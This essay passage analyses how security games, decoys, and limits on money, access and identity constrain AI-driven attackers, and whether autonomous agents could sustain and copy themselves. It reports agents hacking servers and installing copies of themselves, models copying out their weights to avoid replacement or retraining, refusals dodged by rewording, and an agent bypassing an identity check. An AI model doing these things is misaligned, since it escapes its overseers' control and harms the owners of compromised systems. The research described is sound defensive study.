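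A defense that relies on offenders' ignorance can fail if they learn the truth. Clarke and Weisburd mention crackdowns on drink-driving that lost their effect once drivers discovered how small the risk of being caught was. Random protection doesn't have this weakness. For example, they suggest fitting hidden tracking devices free of charge to a random selection of cars and leaving the outside unmarked. Owners who buy a device themselves like to advertise it, which helps thieves identify the cars without one.

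A thief might then know that exactly one car in ten has a tracker without knowing whether a particular car does. If he steals 20 cars, the chance that at least one has a tracker is 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88 percent. Repeated attempts helped the attacker who was looking for a gap, but here each additional theft makes the thief more likely to have taken a car with a tracker.

Security games extend this idea to a defender who has too few guards to cover every target. The defender commits to a plan, and the attacker learns it before choosing a target. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. Suppose one guard has to protect two warehouses. A thief can take $5,000 from warehouse A or $4,000 from warehouse B, but gets nothing from the guarded one. If the guard always stands at A, the thief goes to B and takes $4,000.

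Suppose the guard chooses at random each night and stands at A with probability p. The thief can expect $5,000 × (1 − p) from A and $4,000 × p from B. The guard limits him most by making these equal, which happens when p is 5/9. Either warehouse is then worth about $2,222 to the thief. He can't do better by learning the whole plan, including the value of p, or by watching the guard last night, because he still won't know where the guard is tonight.

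An AI attacker could weaken this defence in two ways. First, if it can see where the guard is and strike before he moves, it no longer has to guess which target is protected, so defenders would have to change their arrangements faster than software can observe and act. Second, its operator could send one instance to each warehouse on the same night. He would collect an average of $4,444, and one instance would always run into the guard. A gang that did this would lose a member to prison every night. Random protection deters the operator only if he loses something he values when an instance runs into the guard, such as a method that no longer works once defenders have seen it.

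### How reliably attackers choose the better target

The thief in this example always picks whichever warehouse pays more, but real people make mistakes. Researchers often describe those mistakes with the quantal response model, in which better targets are more likely choices but not certain ones:

**probability of choosing target i = exp(λ × Uᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(λ × Uⱼ)**

Uᵢ is the utility of target i, and the sum on the right covers all the targets. As *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) explains, λ represents how rational the attacker is. When λ is zero, he chooses at random, and as it rises, he comes closer to always choosing the best target. With two targets worth 5 and 4, he chooses the better one 62 percent of the time when λ is 0.5 and 99 percent of the time when λ is 5.

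According to *Beyond Best Response* (2026), psychology experiments substantially support the model as a rough approximation of how people choose. The paper takes its values of λ from studies of people in physical security games, and argues that planning for a perfect attacker can be a mistake even if the attacker is quite good. Such a plan tends to leave several targets tied, like the two warehouses, so a small error in the defender's estimates can determine which one the attacker hits. Planning for an attacker who sometimes errs moves the guards only slightly and makes the plan much more robust. However, the gains were modest, and the tests covered only two networks, both built from the same eight software flaws. *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024) applies the same formula to defenders, who also make mistakes when they spend their security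 budgets.

None of this gives a value of λ for AI agents, but one experiment compares their choices with people's. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, summarises a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton. They gave 21 AI models 174 questions about material an intruder might find, such as lists of files and web traffic, and compared the answers with those of 47 professional human testers in an earlier study. The models correctly identified 78 percent of the real weaknesses and the people 44 percent, so the models came closer to the best choice.

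Choosing consistently helps an attacker only if he judges the targets correctly. Suppose the target worth 5 is a decoy and the target worth 4 is real. An erratic attacker with a λ of 0.5 hits the real target 38 percent of the time, while a consistent one with a λ of 5 hits it less than 1 percent of the time. But if the consistent attacker recognizes the decoy, he will almost always hit the real target.

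### Decoys and human attackers

A decoy can restore some of the uncertainty that easy testing removes, because an attacker whose test seems to succeed may have found a fake. In the Tularosa study, more than 130 professionals whose job is to attack their clients' networks each spent a day on a simulated company network with 50 real computers. For some of them, the network also contained 50 decoys, which looked real in a scan but resisted every attack. Some participants learned beforehand that the network might contain deception, whether or not it did.

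*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the results for 123 of the participants and found that decoys affected behaviour most when the attackers knew there might be some. According to a summary in *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), the warning alone made attackers work harder and get less far, even when they couldn't reliably tell which computers were decoys. A defender could therefore gain by announcing decoys without installing any, like the bus company with its dummy cameras, at least until someone checked and found there were none.

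An earlier experiment, *The Moonraker Study* by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, put the deception on the computers themselves. The deception prevented participants from completing a data theft and left them more confused and surprised. An AI agent may not feel confused, but it can still waste its budget on a fake computer.

### Whether AI agents take the bait

In a questionnaire study by Prinos and colleagues, models chose to attack planted traps 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for people. When a model had identified a trap in its written reasoning, it still chose to attack the trap 73 percent of the time. But a model loses nothing by marking a trap for attack on a questionnaire. An agent in a real network, whose operator wants to stay hidden, might be more careful.

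The traps reduced people's attacks on the real weaknesses by 22 percent. They produced no statistically significant reduction among the models, which tended to attack both the traps and the real weaknesses. An attacker that can try everything doesn't have to choose between the decoy and the real target, so the calculation with utilities of 5 and 4 overestimates how well decoys work.

It seems to matter a good deal where the decoy is. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, first placed decoys next to a page that leaked a working key to some protected records. In two runs with decoys, a small AI model ignored them, read the leaked key and took the records. He then compared three versions of the system, with 20 runs of an even smaller model on each:

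| Version | Records stolen | Attacker identified and shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Page leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Page removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Page gives a fake key that raises an alarm | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Ghifiardi concludes that all of the prevention came from repairing the weakness and that the decoy added detection. The first conclusion is less certain than it looks, because the theft rate was already zero without the decoy, so the decoy could not have lowered it. Detection is still valuable, since a criminal who can test 100 companies unnoticed is in a much better position than one who sets off an alarm at the first. But in another of Ghifiardi's experiments, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key took the fake one and was shut out, so companies that use AI agents themselves can't assume that only intruders will take the decoy.

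### Sending the attacker to a copy

Several systems try to steer agents away from the real target. *AgentSnare* (2026) builds a fake environment that grows as the agent explores it. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentSnare prevented every real break-in on 15 test tasks, while a similar system, AgentTrap, reduced successful attacks only from 95.8 to 79.2 percent. Both systems leave the real weakness within reach, so they work only while the agent prefers the bait.

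Roh and colleagues tried to remove that choice. Before any attack, an AI model reads the code of a web application and plans decoys for it. Once a visitor touches a decoy, or attacks somewhere the model had predicted, the system sends all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. They tested the system against Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an attack tool that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions.

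| Attacker and tasks | Real break-ins without the defence | Real break-ins with it | Attacks that worked only on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

Nine of ARTEX's 40 tasks in the second row had no valid run with the defence, so the zero there is based on 31 tasks. The last column is the most relevant to displacement, because an attacker has to know that he has failed before he looks for another target. In these runs, ARTEX had a working attack and no obvious sign that it had reached the wrong place. A good copy may therefore hold an attacker who would move on if he met a lock. Roh and colleagues did not test this, since each agent had only one application to attack.

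The tests also did not compare the copy with blocking the same visitors, which might have prevented just as many break-ins. In half of the valid runs on the 40 tasks, the system needed more than six requests to identify ARTEX as an attacker, and an attack that succeeds before that identification hits the real application. An attacker who returns under a new identity is also treated as an ordinary visitor again.

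### Making tests expensive again

Decoys can also undermine the assumption that testing is quick. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, studied agents that search a program's source code for flaws. In 300 runs with one model, checking a suspected flaw took 11 times as long as suspecting it. The agents suspected 32 flaws per run on average, started to check 24, and abandoned most of those checks. The researchers therefore added harmless code that looks like a serious flaw and is very hard to rule out as one.

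The apparent flaw can be reached only by meeting a condition that no input can meet. In one version, the input must be a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by a large number N. The defender makes N by multiplying two secret prime numbers, and picks a remainder that no square can leave. With N = 3 × 7 = 21, for example, no square leaves a remainder of 5. Anyone can confirm that by trying the numbers from 0 to 20, but when N has hundreds of digits there are far too many to try. The defender can easily check using the two primes, but mathematicians believe the problem is hard for an agent that doesn't have them.

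Across 33 software projects and five models, the decoys reduced the number of real flaws the agents found by between 39 and 60 percent. Between 31 and 52 percent of the agents' output went to the decoys. The decoys make an attack more expensive but do not prevent it. If the number of flaws an agent finds rises in proportion to its budget, an attacker could make up the loss by spending about 1.6 to 2.5 times as much.

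*AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) found that simpler traps, such as false hints and fake solutions in hacking challenges, slowed agents similarly. Agents that still solved a challenge typically needed 20 more turns. The traps' effect on success rates ranged from none to complete failure, depending on the model and the challenge.

### Agents that expect a trap

The agents in AgentLSD had no warning about the traps. *Rouxii* reports that decoys work much less well on agents that know about deception and have instructions for recognising it, whereas in the Tularosa study a warning made decoys more effective against people. But when Zhang and colleagues told agents that there might be decoys in the code, the decoys still reduced the number of real flaws the agents found by 37 percent. The two results for agents most likely differ because some decoys take more effort to check.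 A warned agent can test a suspicious password by trying to log in, but it can't easily rule out a flaw behind an unsolvable equation. People may be worse off with a warning because they have to check everything by hand.

Agents also differ in how carefully they check. Roh and colleagues told both of their attackers to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.8 never reported a planted secret as genuine in 80 runs with decoys, while ARTEX did so in 30 of 110 valid runs. In 20 of those 30, none of ARTEX's attacks had worked on either the application or the copy, so its operator would have received only a false report of success.

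False successes could protect companies that have no decoys. An operator who knows that some of his agents' findings are fake has to check all of them, and using a planted password alerts the company that planted it. If one stolen password in ten were a plant, he would be in the same position as the car thief, with an 88 percent chance of setting off at least one alarm in 20 tries. Unlike the children on the buses, he could know the exact odds and still be unable to avoid the planted passwords. None of these experiments tested whether decoys at one company reduce attacks on others, and the effect would depend on how much an alarm harms the operator.

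## Limits set by access, money, identity and other people

Even a burglar with endless patience and no fear of prison needs something worth stealing. David Weisburd and Cody Telep argued in 2012 that offenders blocked in one place may well find nothing worth stealing elsewhere, because crime is tied to particular places. Some street corners have a great deal of crime year after year, while other streets have almost none. A corner may have more crime because it has a shop that cashes cheques, whose customers leave carrying money. If the police make that corner too risky, a robber gains nothing by moving one street over unless people carry cash there too.

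Effort, fear and ignorance make other targets less attractive to an offender. In the cases in this section, the offender has no other target, so more patience or better information would not help.

### Targets without a substitute

A criminal who wants money and fails to rob one company can try thousands of others online. An attacker who wants a particular file has fewer alternatives, but people often copy files, as the Australian health agency had done on its test server. If a company keeps its customer records in five systems, an attacker who can't get into the best-guarded one can try the other four.

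Permission is harder to copy. Only a bank can release money from its customers' accounts, and only a program's maker can sign an update that its users' computers will accept. An attacker who needs that signature can't get it by copying the program. An attacker may also need to reach particular physical equipment. Someone who wants to black out one city has to reach the equipment that supplies it, even if a power station 500 miles away is badly defended.

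An attacker may also have no substitute for some of its own resources. An AI attacker needs a capable model and computers to run it on, and somebody has to pay for both. It may also need accounts that require an identity, or a person to approve something or do physical work.

### Access to a capable model

Companies that sell access to a model can refuse to serve an attacker. Google, for example, screens requests to its Gemini models with classifiers (programs that flag likely misuse), builds protections into the models, and disables malicious accounts. But an attacker can download a model and run it on his own computer, where no company can ban him.

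In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at the safety group Palisade Research asked AI agents to break into a server and install a working copy of an AI model on it. The Qwen agents copied their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which anyone can download. The Claude and GPT agents could not copy themselves because their developers keep the weights private, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

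| Model | Released | Refused the task | Installed a working copy when it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 14% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 56% | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (downloadable) | By May 2026 | 19% | 33% |

Refusals were a weak obstacle. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, but an attacker can ask again. A larger Qwen model refused 62 percent of the time in the first round of tests, but rewording the request could avoid a refusal. Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it not to refuse.

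An attacker who can't get the newest models loses some ability. The best downloadable model in the test did twice as well as a Claude model about six months older, but it did much worse than the next Claude model. The comparison is rough because the agents used different software.

A gap of a few months between models matters mainly when the target is strong. A criminal limited to a model like GPT-5.6 Sol would probably never get into AISI's Zero Energy network, however often he tried, while one with GPT-6 Astra probably would. If downloadable models keep improving, banning him from the stronger model gives the owners of such networks some time to prepare but doesn't protect them permanently.

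He may not have to wait, because he can steal access to the newest models. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the average price of stolen accounts for services such as Gemini and Claude more than doubled on criminal markets this year. Attackers would be unlikely to pay more if free models worked just as well, so the rise suggests that access is still a limit, though one that money can overcome.

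### Computing and money

Attackers also steal computing power. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes intruders who break into companies' cloud accounts and run AI models at the companies' expense. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that the intruders had switched on AI services that several of the victims had never used. In some cases the charges passed $100,000 in a day. Muncaster (2026) reports in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* that charges at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone cut off access.

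Some thieves resell stolen access to AI models. *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) describes a service that offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate plan. Google linked the service to an attacker who left one victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. Covering that bill would have taken more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions, which helps explain why Google thinks the seller depends on stolen accounts. At $60 a month, a customer could run attacks for almost three months for $168, the cost of AISI's median successful attack on Zero Energy.

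These cases come from companies that called in Google's incident response team, so they are probably among the worst. Still, they show that an attacker can spend a victim's money instead of his own. A defender can restore the limit by capping what each cloud account can spend. If every account had a cap of $1,000 a day, a thief would have to find and steal 1,000 accounts to take $1 million in computing in one day. But one attacker was already creating and deleting short-lived accounts within a victim's cloud to avoid controls, so the company would also need a cap on its total spending.

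The technology news site SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects a China-linked espionage group of running downloadable models inside hacked cloud accounts, where commercial AI companies can't monitor them. Such a group avoids being banned by an AI company and paying for the computing. It still needs powerful graphics processors, which cloud companies ration. In another intrusion, the attacker had to apply for a larger allowance in the victim's name.

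An agent with no operator and no stolen account would have to earn enough to cover its running costs. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six agents could do this over about 12 weeks. The agents started with a balance of $600, paid for their computing out of it, and counted as dead when it ran out. None earned enough to keep going, so the researchers began paying an allowance of $15 a day. The first income came in mid-June, when a stranger bought one agent's book of essays for $5, a third of the daily allowance.

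Masumori and colleagues attribute the agents' failure to both the agents and their environment. A model that solves assigned problems well was much worse at finding problems whose solution would keep it running. The agents used models from mid-2026 or earlier, so current models might earn more. The agents also tried to earn money honestly, so their failure is weak evidence about how an agent willing to steal would do.

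### Accounts and identity checks

Many of the obstacles the OpenLife agents met were identity checks. Websites asked for phone numbers, set puzzles meant to exclude software, and rejected logins. People had to create the agents' accounts. Masumori and colleagues conclude that agents are tolerated on the internet as tools but excluded when they act for themselves.

An identity check is only a small obstacle for a human-operated agent, because its operator can sign up in their own name or someone else's. Task-driven agents have sometimes found ways around such checks. One that could not buy a phone number, for example, registered with a disposable email address instead. This worked because the registry accepted an email address as proof of identity, but it would not have worked for opening a bank account. A check protects more when it requires something the agent can't get by trying many providers,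 such as an in-person visit.

Anyone who holds the right key can spend cryptocurrency, and Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that some cloud and AI services already accept it. An AI agent could therefore buy computing without a bank account. It would still depend on any hosting company or identity-checked account that it could not replace, and closing that account would stop it even if it had money left.

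Stolen identities weaken all of these checks. A cloud provider that carefully verifies its customers still serves a thief who logs in as one of them. Verification stops the thief from opening a new account, so the thief has to find a verified customer who left a password in public view. Attackers in Google's cases often found such passwords in published code.

### People who have to agree

Some attacks can't succeed unless a person agrees to something. In the switching condition, the attacker's chance of success is then the chance that the person agrees multiplied by the chance that the rest of the attack works. If the person never agrees, the expected gain is zero, even if the attempt takes less money or effort.

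Suppose the criminal in the earlier examples asks an office's accounts clerk to pay a forged invoice for $1,000. His agent can prepare and send it for $12, and he doesn't fear arrest. If the clerk phones the supplier before every payment, he gains nothing however many invoices he sends her. But if he can write to 100 offices and each clerk has an independent 2 percent chance of paying, each invoice costs him $12 and brings in $20 on average. The chance that at least one clerk pays is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

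A firm refusal stops an attacker only if nobody else can give him what he wants. The maintainer who rejected an agent's malicious code controlled access to one project, and a criminal who would settle for any widely used program could have written to hundreds of other maintainers. Asking the same person again is usually less promising than asking someone new, because people remember the first attempt. A clerk who gets a second forged invoice is likely to warn her colleagues, who would then be harder to deceive too.

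This could change if companies let AI agents make such decisions. One OpenLife agent accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it. A careless clerk might do the same, but clerks at other companies wouldn't necessarily share her carelessness. If 100 companies used the same model to approve invoices, a forgery that deceived one instance might deceive them all. An attacker could look for such a forgery by testing many on his own copy of the model, and might then succeed on his first attempt against the real companies. A phone call to the supplier would still stop him if a rule required it and the agent couldn't skip it.

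### People for hire

Physical tasks are the hardest for software to do, so an AI agent has to persuade or pay a person to do them. AI agents can hire people through the website RentAHuman, which advertises more than 787,000 profiles in over 100 countries. Errands include collecting a package or inspecting a shop, and the site holds the payment until the work is complete.

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined 303 tasks from the site's early days. About a third (99) came through channels built for software, which suggests that agents posted many of them, though a person can use those channels too. Mehta and Deshkumar found six kinds of abuse, including impersonation and fraud involving credentials. An agent that can't pass an identity check could in principle hire someone who can, so the check would stop it only if nobody able to pass was willing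 to take the job.

However, a profile on a website does not guarantee that the person will turn up. A reporter for Ars Technica looked for work on RentAHuman for two days and earned nothing (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026), so real demand at the time may have been small. The Debrief quotes the computer scientist Michael Wellman, who sees little difference between the site and older ones for odd jobs. It also notes that the money comes from the agent's human operator, whom a self-directed agent could not rely on for funds.

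Someone who collects a package may not know that he is helping a criminal. This makes him easier to recruit than an accomplice, who would want a share and might fear prison, but he also has no reason to keep quiet and can describe the errand to the police. The agent also has to find a new person in every town. It can start 50 instances of its software at once, but it still needs 50 people to read the message, agree, travel and do the work properly. In the switching condition, hired help therefore adds to the attempt cost every time, much as it would for a human criminal, and each new person might refuse or lead to detection.

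### Whether an agent could keep itself running

All these limits would matter most to a self-directed agent, since it would have no operator to supply what it lacked. Researchers disagree about whether it could obtain those things itself. In July 2023, the evaluation group METR described a potential threat it called autonomous replication and adaptation, in which agents acquire resources, copy themselves and cope with new obstacles. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) calls copying an essential step towards a fleet of agents that nobody controls.

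Qu and colleagues argue that such agents are a near-term possibility and reduce the question to two conditions. An agent's expected income must cover its running costs, and new copies must appear faster than people shut existing ones down. These agents still pursue a goal that a developer set, so the most likely first case may be an agent that somebody launches and then abandons.

Qu and colleagues admit that the evidence on agents' income is poor. In a 2025 test based on real freelance projects, the best agents completed 2.5 percent of them, though today's models would presumably do much better. Qu and colleagues also cite a man who said his agent had earned about $200 in a week by publishing blog posts. One model's developer puts its running cost at about $1 an hour, or $168 a week, so an agent like his might have made a small profit. But this is one person's account of one good week, and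 the income came through a platform that could have closed his account.

AI models have improved faster at copying themselves than at earning money. The success rate of Claude models in Air and colleagues' test rose from 6 to 81 percent in less than a year. The researchers also started one Qwen agent on a computer in Canada with a single instruction. It broke into a server in the United States and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy reached one in India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no person intervened.

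Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade, warned that soon "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, other experts doubted that the agents would manage this outside the laboratory, and one compared the test environments to "soft jelly". Air and colleagues concede much of this. Each server had one easy weakness and no defences, the application on it held the password the agent needed, and the agent knew the server's address. Every server also had a graphics processor powerful enough to run the model, and few computers on the internet have one. Air and colleagues think finding such servers is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test that step.

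Whether the copies multiply or die out depends on how often they find suitable servers, so the laboratory success rate alone can't predict it. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. For a rough calculation, suppose each copy survives for ten days and a third of its attempts on suitable servers succeed. To replace itself, it has to find a suitable server at least once every 3.3 days. If it finds one a day, it leaves about three copies, and the population roughly triples every ten days. If it finds one a month, it leaves an average of 0.1 copies, and the population dies out.

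Failed attempts don't necessarily stop an AI-driven worm from spreading. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a test of such a worm on an isolated network, using a model that needs only one graphics processor. Individual attacks were fragile, but copies of the worm kept returning to difficult targets until they broke into one. To stop the worm, defenders would have to find every copy. However, the copies would also use up the easiest servers and alert their owners, so finding new servers to infect should become harder as the worm spreads.

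Another objection is that centralised control could limit such agents. Cloud companies could look for accounts that buy computing automatically, and websites could demand proof that a customer is human. Qu and colleagues reply that this would reduce the number of agents but could not rule them out. That is probably true, but the risk to most potential victims depends on how many agents there are. Qu and colleagues answer that a few agents can do lasting harm if they are hard to shut down, as early computer viruses did.

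Theft may decide the dispute, because an agent that runs on stolen computers has almost no running costs and could meet the first of Qu and colleagues' conditions without any income. The OpenLife agents' failure to earn a living would then be irrelevant. But stolen computing attracts attention, especially when a company gets a bill for $100,000 in a day. An agent that uses little enough to escape notice also has less computing for finding its next server.

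The most capable models, run by leading companies, would also have to get their own weights out of the company and then find the specialised machines needed to run them. A small downloadable model has neither problem, but it is much less capable, so it would mostly be confined to badly defended servers. Air and colleagues expect this difference to shrink as small models improve.

Models have tried to copy themselves in some tests, usually in response to something specific in their situation. Air and colleagues cite one study in which more than half of the models tried it under operational pressure, and another in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to outside servers after being told they would be replaced. In a third, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials after researchers had trained it on documents saying that it would be retrained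 to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5 percent in a control group. By the end of 2025, AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, although models' measured ability to copy themselves had risen from 5 to 60 percent in two years. The OpenLife researchers removed an instruction against seeking self-preservation and still saw no attempt to escape their control. A person who deliberately releases a self-copying agent therefore seems a more immediate danger than an agent that decides to leave. That person can provide the first computer, the first account and the instruction to spread.
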